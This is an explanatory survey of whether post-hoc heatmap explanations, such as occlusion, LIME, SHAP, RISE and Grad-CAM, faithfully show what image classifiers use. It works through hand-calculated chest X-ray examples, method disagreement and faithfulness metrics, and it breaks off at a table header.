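# Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Explanations: Does a Heatmap Show What a Classifier Uses?

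## What does it mean for a heatmap to be faithful?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a score for each of a set of categories, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell by reading those parameters why a particular X-ray got a high score. A post-hoc explanation is an account of one of the classifier's outputs, produced by a separate procedure that probes the classifier after it has been trained. For images, this is usually a heatmap, a layer of colour over the picture that marks the parts that supposedly drove the score. The heatmap is faithful if what it conveys about the classifier is true. Doctors, auditors and developers use heatmaps to check whether a classifier responds to the right things, so an unfaithful heatmap can mislead them.

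### Scores, features and attributions

Like most of the field, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) treats a classifier as a function *f*, regardless of how it is built. The function takes a list of numbers *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*_d) and returns a single score *f*(*x*), the evidence for one class. The classifier's decision comes from comparing that score with a threshold or with the scores of the other classes. The score being explained is usually a probability or a logit, the raw number that a network computes before converting it into a probability.

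The entries of *x* are the features. In a table of patient records, a feature is a column, such as age, and in a text it is a word. In an image it is a pixel, but single pixels mean little to people, so many methods group them into patches. Whoever makes the explanation chooses the grouping, which limits what the explanation can show. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". It responds to a tint spread over the whole picture, which no selection of patches can show.

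An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, each meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the classifier's score. A heatmap displays an attribution by colouring each pixel or patch according to its number. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as always relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. For object recognition, the paper suggests a black image as the baseline.

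Contributions are easy to calculate for a linear score. If *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, the input is (1, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0), then the score is 5, of which *x*₁ contributes 3 and *x*₂ contributes 2. Few people would dispute that split. For deep networks, which are not linear, the methods give different answers.

Heatmap methods fall into three broad families. Perturbation methods alter the input and record how the score changes. Occlusion covers one patch at a time. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, hides random sets of patches and fits a small linear model to the resulting scores. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the score over all orders in which features can be added. RISE applies many random masks and averages them, weighting each by the score it leaves. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel. The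 plain gradient does this for small changes to the input, while Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each pixel's total by how much that pixel changed. The third family uses quantities inside the network. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which yields a coarse grid (14 by 14 cells for some well-known networks). Attention rollout multiplies a transformer's attention weights layer by layer to trace how much each patch feeds into the output.

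These methods can give different answers even about one variable. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the whole rise in the score is due to *x*. The plain gradient at *x* = 2 is zero because the function is flat there, but Integrated Gradients returns 1. Methods also disagree widely on real models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Either some of those explanations are wrong about the model or they measure different things, and we can't tell which without some idea of what makes an explanation correct.

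### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. This distinction was drawn for language models and is the standard starting point. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still uses this definition of faithfulness but describes validating it as an open problem.

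Chest X-rays show why the two need separating. Radiology technicians often place a small metal token in the corner of the image, and its style differs between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from two hospital systems, one with a pneumonia rate of 34.2% and the other with 1.2%. Ranking patients' pneumonia risk by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A network they trained to identify the hospital was right for over 99.9% of the X-rays from these two systems, and its heatmaps highlighted the token. Those heatmaps come from the hospital-identifying network, not a pneumonia classifier, so they establish only that a shortcut was available.

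*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) provides evidence that classifiers do use shortcuts. Heatmaps of their COVID-19 classifiers often highlighted the laterality markers, which label left and right on the film. Replacing a marker with one typical of the COVID-positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Both changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

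Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies only on the hospital token in the corner of the image, and it flags a patient who has a visible lesion in the left lung. One method produces a heatmap that highlights the lesion. A radiologist would find this heatmap plausible, but it is unfaithful, because the classifier would have given the same score to healthy lungs with that token. Another method produces a heatmap that highlights the token, which is faithful because it shows what the classifier used, though it is implausible and looks like a malfunction. The plausible heatmap is more dangerous because it encourages trust in a classifier that doesn't deserve it. Jacovi and Goldberg raise the same concern about courts, where a judge might see a prediction of reoffending alongside a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its prediction.

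Faithfulness is measured against the model, not the task, so a bad classifier can have a good heatmap. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It became in effect a snow detector, and LIME's map for a misclassified husky marked the snow. Before seeing any maps, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, but the maps were useful because they showed what the flawed classifier was using.

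Jacovi and Goldberg argue that measures of faithfulness should not rely on human judgements of an explanation's quality or on human-made reference answers, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help its users without being faithful. In their example, a text heatmap highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but none of the maps would show what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg also oppose treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will be wrong on some inputs. They suggest asking how far one can rely on it for a given model, task or kind of input.

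Research on medical images often departs from this rule because radiologists' outlines of lesions are available and tempting to use. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) counts a heatmap as faithful only if it overlaps expert-marked regions better than control boxes do and covering the highlighted patches affects the output. That standard is fair for deciding whether to use a system on patients, but it would reject the accurate map of the token because it tests the classifier as well as the explanation.

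Overlap with a lesion can also improve without a clear gain on tests of the model's behaviour. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained brain-tumour classifiers with and without an extra objective that keeps Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the extra objective, the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%. They also ran three tests that remove or restore highlighted regions and track the classifier's score. The new training did better on one, the old training did better on another, and the third was a tie. The study used one dataset and one network design. Removal tests also have weaknesses, so they may have missed a change in faithfulness, but the gain in overlap is not evidence of one.

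A plausible heatmap does not reliably indicate a correct diagnosis. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured how strongly heatmaps concentrated on the chest region across 303,768 decisions per model. For their convolutional network at the training hospital, this measure separated correct alarms from false ones no better than chance (0.484, where 0.5 is chance), while the classifier's own confidence scored 0.646. At two hospitals in Vietnam, the same measure was somewhat informative (0.618). These results concern correctness rather than faithfulness, since a heatmap can accurately show what a classifier used even when the classifier's answer is wrong.

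A faithful highlight can correctly show where a classifier's information came from and still mislead readers about what that information was. In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg examine text classifiers with two parts, a selector that picks out some words and a predictor that receives only those words. The highlighted words are faithful by construction. But the selector could encode its answer in the positions of the words it selects, for example by highlighting the start of the text for one class and the end for another, and the meaning of the words would then be irrelevant. For one such system, a classifier that received only the positions of the highlights reached 41.4% accuracy on a news-topic task where chance is 25%, though this doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions.

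### Three meanings of "uses"

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines a faithful heatmap as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. This is a sensible working definition, but "influences" is ambiguous. When people say that a classifier uses a feature, they may mean that the feature is necessary (the score would change if the feature changed), that it is sufficient (the feature alone would support the score), or that the computation inside the network runs through it.

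Suppose a pneumonia classifier gives a high score whenever an X-ray contains the hospital token, a lesion, or both. If a patient's X-ray contains both, covering either one leaves the score high because the other is still visible. So neither feature is necessary for a high score, and each is sufficient. Whether the classifier uses the lesion depends on how it computes the score. One network might detect the token and lesion in parallel and pass on the stronger signal. Another might shut off its lesion detector whenever it detects a token. The two networks return identical scores for every possible X-ray, but in the second, the lesion played no part in computing this patient's score.

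If the classifier had required both the token and the lesion, each would have been necessary but neither sufficient. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function of this type, which returns the smaller of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. For an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients credits the whole score to *x*₁ and none to *x*₂, even though setting *x*₂ to zero would reduce the score to zero. A reader would therefore be mistaken to think that zero credit means removing *x*₂ would make no difference. Shapley values split the credit evenly, and Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between the two answers as somewhat subjective.

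Sufficiency and necessity can be defined more or less strictly. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes a feature as sufficient if it guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. Even in the paper's simple linear example, no single feature meets this definition. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) bases its definitions on average scores. Here *f*_S(*x*) is the average score when the pixels in a set *S* keep their values and random draws replace the rest. The set is sufficient if *f*_S(*x*) is within a small tolerance of the original score *f*(*x*). It is necessary if keeping only the pixels outside *S* gives an average score within that tolerance of the average when no pixels are kept.

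In examples from a classifier that detects bleeding in brain CT images, the sufficient sets marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary sets included at least part of every haemorrhage. Both kinds of map can be right about the same classifier, but someone who read the sufficient set as a full list of what mattered would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the other haemorrhages.

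Necessity and sufficiency both concern input-output behaviour, so anyone can check them by changing the picture and recording the score, without examining the network's internals. Most heatmap research tests claims of this kind. Sundararajan and colleagues go further and require that two networks that give the same output for every input receive the same attributions, a condition they call implementation invariance. Under this condition, the two token-and-lesion networks must share a heatmap, even though they work differently inside.

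Some researchers think that this gives up on faithfulness altogether. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) discusses the explanations that language models give in words. It argues that tests which look only at outputs measure self-consistency, meaning whether the model's outputs agree with each other, and miss its inner workings. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input changes the output, we have learned that the model's reasoning depends on that input in that context. This seems right, but the reply is weaker when the output doesn't change. For example, it would be a mistake to infer that the covered token above played no role.

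Finding out what a model uses internally requires experiments on its internals. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) reports such experiments on language models, using an internal feature that tracks whether the model recognises a name. Pushing this feature far beyond its usual range can make the model decline to answer, but setting it to values that occur on ordinary inputs barely changed how often the model declined. So a feature can track a concept, and even let an experimenter control a behaviour, without the model relying on it much in normal operation. The same caution applies to Grad-CAM and attention rollout, which draw their maps from activations and attention weights, because displaying an internal quantity does not by itself show that the score depends on it.

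## How does perturbing an image produce a heatmap?

Perturbation methods hide parts of an image and turn the classifier's scores for the altered versions into one number per part. Suppose the image is divided into *d* patches, and let *D* be the full set of patches. For any set *S* of patches, let *v*(*S*) be the classifier's score when the patches in *S* are kept and the rest are replaced according to a removal rule, such as painting them grey. *v*(*D*) is the score for the untouched image, and *v*(∅) is the score with everything removed. There are 2^*d* possible sets, so 50 patches give about 10¹⁵ masked images, far too many to run. The methods differ mainly in which of these images they use and how they combine the scores.

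### Occlusion

The simplest method hides one patch at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The attribution of patch *i* is the drop in the score when the square covers it:

*a*ᵢ = *v*(*D*) − *v*(*D* without *i*)

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with the square sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. They also recorded how strongly one of the network's internal feature maps responded at each position of the square, and this did not always match the changes in probability. In a picture of a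 car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering on the car, while the class probability depended most on the wheel.

Occlusion takes fairly little compute. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, ran it with a 64-pixel square that moved in steps of 8 pixels across images 224 pixels wide, which gives 441 positions if the square stays inside the frame. Its weakness is that it tests each patch only while every other patch is visible. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem with decision trees that classify product reviews. Deleting words one by one did poorly at finding the words the trees used, because changing a single word often did not change the prediction.

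### LIME

LIME hides many patches at once. Software first divides the image into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME then draws random sets of super-pixels to keep, greys out the others and collects the classifier's score for each masked image. A mask is a list *z* of ones and zeros, with *z*ᵢ = 1 if patch *i* is visible. To these scores LIME fits a linear model

*g*(*z*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*z*₁ + … + *b*_d*z*_d

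by choosing the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(*z*) · [*v*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

where *v*(*z*) is the score for the image masked by *z*, and the sum runs over the sampled masks. The coefficient *b*ᵢ is the attribution of patch *i*. The weight π(*z*) is exp(−distance²/σ²), where the distance is between the masked image and the original. Lightly masked images therefore count for more, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.

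To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only *K* patches to have a non-zero coefficient. They select those patches with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients by ordinary least squares. In their best-known example, which used *K* = 10, a network mislabelled an acoustic guitar as electric, and the map for "electric guitar" marked the fretboard. Each image explanation took about ten minutes on 2016 hardware.

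A linear model adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent a patch that matters only when another patch is present. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the original image, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how badly the linear model fits the classifier's scores on the masked images and showing the user this error, which a heatmap alone does not include.

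### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the players who produced it. For an image, start with every patch hidden and restore the patches one at a time in some order. Credit each patch with the change in the score at the moment it returns, then average that credit over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, build their SHAP method on this average, which in the notation above is

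φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out patch *i*, and |*S*| is the number of patches in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the patches in *S* come back before *i*. Along any single order, the changes add up to *v*(*D*) − *v*(∅), so the Shapley values add up to that total too. This property is called completeness, and neither occlusion nor LIME guarantees it.

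Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions must add up to the score, absent features must receive nothing, and a feature's attribution must not fall if a change to the model raises or preserves its contribution in every context. Shapley values are unique only for a given *v*. Grey paint and blur, for example, produce different functions *v*, each with its own Shapley values. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) point out in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* that several methods can satisfy the same axioms and still contradict each other in practice.

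The exact formula needs all 2^*d* masked images. KernelSHAP avoids this by fitting the same linear model as LIME, with no limit on the number of patches and with these weights:

π(*S*) = (*d* − 1) / [ C(*d*, |*S*|) · |*S*| · (*d* − |*S*|) ]

Here C(*d*, |*S*|) is the number of ways to choose |*S*| patches out of *d*. With four patches, a mask that keeps one or three of them has weight 1/4, and a mask that keeps two has weight 1/8. For the fully hidden and fully visible images the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite and the linear model must match the classifier's scores for those two images exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that this regression over all masks returns the Shapley values. In practice KernelSHAP uses only a sample of masks. They report that it takes fewer runs of the classifier to reach similar accuracy than averaging over sampled orders.

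KernelSHAP gives nearly empty images as much weight as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives more weight to images close to the original. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that switching between the two weightings significantly changes how non-linear effects are credited to features.

### RISE

RISE also uses random masks but fits no model to the scores. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel λ as the classifier's average score over all random masks *M* that keep the pixel:

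importance(λ) = E[ *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*) | *M*(λ) = 1 ]

Here ⊙ multiplies each pixel of the image *I* by the mask's value at that pixel, so hidden pixels turn black. RISE estimates this average by adding up the masks, each weighted by the score of its masked image, and dividing the sum by the number of masks and by the mask's expected value.

Hiding pixels independently would require an enormous number of masks, and small scattered changes can change a network's score sharply. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start from a coarse 7 × 7 grid and keep each cell with probability 1/2. They enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. The soft edges and random shifts let the method assign a value to every pixel without using super-pixels. They used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another, but some maps were still noisy. On a photograph of sheep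 in which the network also detected a cow, the map for "cow" marked the one black sheep.

RISE averages the classifier's score over the masks that keep a pixel but does not subtract the average over the masks that hide it. A pixel with no effect on the classifier therefore gets the average score over all masks instead of zero, so only the differences between pixels in a RISE map indicate which ones matter.

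### Optimised masks

Instead of trying masks at random, a method can search for one good mask. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi introduced a well-known version in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), which looks for a small region whose removal lowers the score as much as possible. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, write the aim as choosing the set *S* that minimises

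*v*(*D* without *S*) + λ|*S*|

where λ is now a price per removed patch. A low price allows large regions, and a high price confines the mask to whatever lowers the score most per patch. Since nobody can try every set, the mask takes values between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts them step by step. That requires the network's gradients, which occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE do without. Later methods reverse the search and look for a small region that keeps the score high by itself.

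### Three choices behind every method

Covert and colleagues show that 26 explanation methods, including all of those above, can each be defined by three choices: how to remove features, which model output to measure, and how to summarise the effects. These choices can be combined freely, so Covert and colleagues also built and compared more than 60 new methods from different combinations.

The removal rule determines what *v*(*S*) means. Occlusion and RISE set hidden pixels to a constant, and KernelSHAP fills them with values from other examples in the dataset. Researchers disagree about which distribution those values should come from. Masked images can also look so unnatural that the classifier reacts to the masking itself. Fong and Vedaldi's method blurs the hidden region. Covert and colleagues object that blurring doesn't fully remove it, because a large, smooth object such as a mountain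 survives blurring and the score still depends on the hidden pixels.

The heatmap usually shows how perturbations change the score for one class, but it can also show how they change the model's error, in which case it marks what made the prediction more or less correct. The same classifier can also produce different heatmaps depending on whether the score is a probability or a logit. Suppose a logit starts at −2 and each of two patches adds 4. With no patches, one patch or both, the logit is −2, 2 or 6, and the probability is about 0.12, 0.88 or 0.998. Occluding either patch alone lowers the logit by 4, half of the total rise, but lowers the probability by only about 0.12, although the two patches together raised it by 0.88.

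The summary turns up to 2^*d* scores into *d* numbers or a single region. Covert and colleagues show that several other summaries are special cases of LIME's regression without its limit on the number of patches. If only the full image and the images with one missing patch get weight, the coefficients are the occlusion values. KernelSHAP's weights give Shapley values, and equal weights give Banzhaf values. A patch's Banzhaf value is the average score with the patch visible minus the average score with it hidden.

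### One example by hand

We can simplify the pneumonia example from the previous section by reducing the X-ray to two patches, one with the hospital token and one with the lesion. Both are present, and hiding a patch sets it to 0. The OR classifier gives a score of 1 if at least one patch is visible, while the AND classifier gives a score of 1 only if both are. Masking can produce only four images, including the one with nothing hidden, so we can work out every method's answer on paper.

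Occlusion gives each patch the drop in score when that patch alone is hidden. Under OR, hiding either patch leaves the score at 1, so each gets 0. Under AND, hiding either patch lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each gets 1. The AND attributions add up to 2, although hiding both patches lowers the score by only 1.

Shapley values average each patch's contribution over the two orders in which the patches can be restored. Under OR, the first patch restored raises the score to 1 and the second adds nothing. Under AND, the first adds nothing and the second raises the score to 1. Each patch comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets 1/2 under both OR and AND.

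If LIME weights the four images equally, a patch's coefficient is the average score with the patch minus the average score without it. This is 1 − 1/2 under OR and 1/2 − 0 under AND, so each patch gets 1/2 again. The constant *b*₀ is 1/4 for OR and −1/4 for AND, but a heatmap doesn't show it. In both cases the linear model is off by 1/4 on each of the four scores.

RISE scores a patch by averaging the classifier's outputs over the masked images in which that patch is visible. With two patches, each kept half the time, there are two such images, one showing both patches and one showing only that patch. An OR classifier outputs 1 for both images, so each patch gets 1. An AND classifier outputs 1 only for the image showing both patches, so each patch gets 1/2.

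The table lists these results as (token, lesion), along with the regions that an optimised mask would select at a low price per patch.

| Method | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| LIME, equal weights | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| RISE | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Smallest region whose removal brings the score to 0 | both patches | either patch |
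| Smallest region that keeps the score at 1 | either patch | both patches |

Under OR, occlusion gives zero to both features that the classifier uses, because the output stays the same when either one is removed alone. Such redundancy is common in photographs, where an animal's ears, muzzle and fur may each be enough to identify it. Shapley values avoid the zero but split the credit. If any one of ten patches were enough, each would get 1/10, so a strong cue that appeared in many places would look faint.

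A different problem with the Shapley and LIME maps is that they are identical for two classifiers that behave very differently. Covering the token leaves the OR classifier's score at 1 but drops the AND classifier's to 0. A doctor could not tell from (1/2, 1/2) whether the alarm would still go off without the token. Covert and colleagues argue that Shapley values give the most complete explanation of any of these summaries, since they divide up the whole score and take interactions into account. But Shapley values don't show the interactions, and here the averaging removes the difference between redundancy and dependence.

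RISE distinguishes the two classifiers only by its absolute values. A third patch that the classifier ignores would get the average score over all masks, which is 3/4 under OR and 1/4 under AND. The token and lesion each score exactly 1/4 more than that patch in both cases, so the two heatmaps look the same if the colours run from each map's lowest value to its highest.

LIME's scores also depend on how it weights the masked images. Suppose each hidden patch multiplies a masked image's weight by *w*, as LIME's exponential formula does when the patches are equally far from grey. Each patch then gets a score of *w*/(1 + *w*) under OR and 1/(1 + *w*) under AND. With *w* = 1, both scores are 1/2. With *w* = 1/4, they are 0.2 and 0.8, and as *w* approaches zero, they approach the occlusion values. Narrowing LIME's neighbourhood therefore separates the two classifiers better, but it also pushes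 the scores of redundant features towards zero.

The optimised masks correspond to the necessary and sufficient sets of the previous section. Where the table lists "either patch", the search returns only one, and which one may depend on details such as the search's starting point. Covert and colleagues warn that selecting one feature from a correlated group in this way can mislead users. The map also depends on the size of the penalty λ. Under OR, removing both patches incurs a penalty of 2λ, so if λ is above 1/2, the optimal mask removes nothing and the map is blank.

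Occlusion reveals more when combined with its reverse, which starts from the fully hidden image and restores a single patch at a time. Under OR, the reverse gives (1, 1) and occlusion gives (0, 0), while under AND the values are swapped. With only two patches, the two maps together are enough to identify the rule. With fifty, neither map covers images that have several patches hidden and several visible, and no set of fifty numbers can record the scores for all 2⁵⁰ combinations.

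### How far methods disagree on real classifiers

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much this matters in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all of them said the raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable, and they looked instead at whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures and applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, with tabular, text and image classifiers. Sarpong and Commey give a single median for this comparison, but the results vary too much between settings for one number to summarize them well.

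On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely. Both methods scored the same super-pixels for a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between their attributions was 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and they shared 95% of their top features. The gradient methods, which score single pixels, agreed much less. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001. On a news classifier, two methods usually placed fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words at the same rank.

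These figures are not directly comparable. The super-pixels came from ready-made outlines of objects, so each image probably had few of them, and a short list is easier to rank consistently than thousands of pixels. Some of the agreement on tabular data was also unavoidable. One dataset, on criminal defendants, had only seven features, and the study compared the top five. Any two sets of five would share at least three features, and random sets would share 71% on average. Rank correlation is more informative there, and it was negative for multiple defendants in 10 of the 15 pairs of methods. Random sampling probably explains little of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than usual.

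A better explanation is that the methods describe the classifier's behaviour on different sets of altered inputs, as Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju argue in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022). They prove that eight methods, including occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear model to the classifier around the input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they fit and in how they measure error. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, and the plain gradient is what remains as the noise shrinks to nothing. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input down towards zero, and gradient-times-input is the limit of very slight scaling. (Grad-CAM falls outside this scheme.)

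This fits the pattern Krishna and colleagues found on the data about defendants. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits the classifier in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the classifier and the best linear model. That distance is large for a strongly non-linear network, so it makes little sense to ask for the best explanation before specifying which changes to the input matter.

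Two maps can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Occlusion and Shapley values disagree about the OR classifier because they compute different quantities, each correctly. Disagreement becomes a problem when people must pick one map without knowing what it measures. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for the defendants data and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it appeared and gradient-times-input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb and 36% had no way to resolve them.

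*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the classifier by adding agreement between explanation methods to its training objective, so developers can control how much the methods disagree. This may produce classifiers that are easier to describe, but agreement is weak evidence that a reader will draw the right conclusion. For example, Shapley values and equal-weight LIME agree perfectly on the two-patch X-ray, but a reader still can't tell from their shared map whether the alarm depends on the token.

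## What must a heatmap get right to count as faithful?

Whether a number on a heatmap is correct depends on what it is supposed to measure. If a lesion gets 0.6, that could mean that the classifier's score would fall by 0.6 without the lesion, that the lesion alone would produce a score of 0.6, or that some rule for dividing the score among parts of the image assigns 0.6 to the lesion. Researchers have turned such interpretations into formal measures of faithfulness, each of which tests a different claim.

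A slightly larger version of the X-ray example makes the differences easy to check. Suppose a pneumonia classifier sees three patches: a lesion (*x*₁), the hospital token (*x*₂) and a laterality marker (*x*₃). Each variable is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the score is

*f* = 0.6 · [*x*₁ AND (*x*₂ OR *x*₃)] + 0.4 · *x*₂

The token adds 0.4 by itself. The lesion adds 0.6, but only if the token or the marker is visible too.

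| Visible patches | Score |
|---|---|
| None, lesion only, or marker only | 0 |
| Token only, or token and marker | 0.4 |
| Lesion and marker | 0.6 |
| Lesion and token, or all three | 1 |

The patient's X-ray contains all three. Occlusion gives the map (0.6, 0.4, 0), with the lesion highest. Shapley values give (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), with the token highest. Both calculations are correct, so we need some other way to decide which map is more faithful.

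### Predicting how the score changes

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a forecast. For any change to the input, the attribution φ implies a change in the score, and running the classifier gives the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two:

INFD(φ) = E[ ( *I* · φ − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)] )² ]

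Here *I* is a random change, *x* − *I* is the altered input, and the forecast *I* · φ is the sum of each feature's change times its attribution. When patches are either visible or hidden, the forecast is the sum of the hidden patches' attributions. Lower infidelity is better.

If *I* hides one randomly chosen patch, the occlusion map has an infidelity of 0, because its values are exactly the drops in score from hiding each patch. The Shapley map has an infidelity of 0.02. If *I* hides two patches, the Shapley map does better, with 0.06 against 0.12 for occlusion. All of occlusion's error comes from hiding the token and the marker together. The map predicts a drop of 0.4, but the score falls from 1 to 0 because the lesion adds nothing to it when both are hidden.

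Yeh and colleagues prove that the optimal explanation method depends on how the test changes the input. For example, occlusion is optimal when the test removes one feature at a time, and Shapley values are optimal when the sets of features it hides follow KernelSHAP's weights. A tester can therefore favour a method, perhaps without noticing, by changing the input the same way the method does. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest hiding square blocks, because deleting scattered pixels removes little information while their neighbours remain.

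Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, set a looser standard. Their measure, often called faithfulness correlation, uses groups *S* of a fixed number of features, sets each group to baseline values, and compares the fall in the score with the group's total attribution:

corr over *S* of ( Σ φᵢ for *i* in *S*, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *S* at baseline) )

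A value of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion. With groups of one, occlusion scores 1 and Shapley scores 0.84. With groups of two, occlusion scores 0.19 and Shapley scores 0.69.

Rescaling the numbers in a map doesn't change the correlation, and neither does adding a constant to all of them when the groups have a fixed size. The map (1.6, 1.4, 1.0) therefore also gets a correlation of 1 with single patches, even though it gives the marker a score of 1.0 and hiding the marker alone changes nothing. This may be good enough for a reader who wants to know which patches matter more than others, but someone who reads the numbers as amounts needs a measure like infidelity.

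### Removing or keeping what is highlighted

People often read a heatmap as a selection, in which the bright part is what mattered. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, proposed two measures for selections. For a selection *R* and the score *f* of the predicted class, they are

comprehensiveness(*R*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency(*R*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*R* alone)

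To apply comprehensiveness or sufficiency to a heatmap, the tester selects its *k* highest-ranked features. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depended on those features, so a large fall in the predicted probability is good when the tester removes them. Sufficiency tests whether they hold enough information to support the prediction, so the probability should fall only slightly when the tester keeps them and removes everything else.

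With *k* = 1, the occlusion map selects the lesion and the Shapley map selects the token. Hiding the lesion lowers the score by 0.6, more than hiding any other patch, and hiding the token lowers it by 0.4, so the lesion is better on comprehensiveness. The token is better on sufficiency because it is the only patch that produces any score by itself. Keeping only the token lowers the score by 0.6, compared with 1.0 for keeping only the lesion.

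| Measure | Occlusion (0.6, 0.4, 0) | Shapley (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
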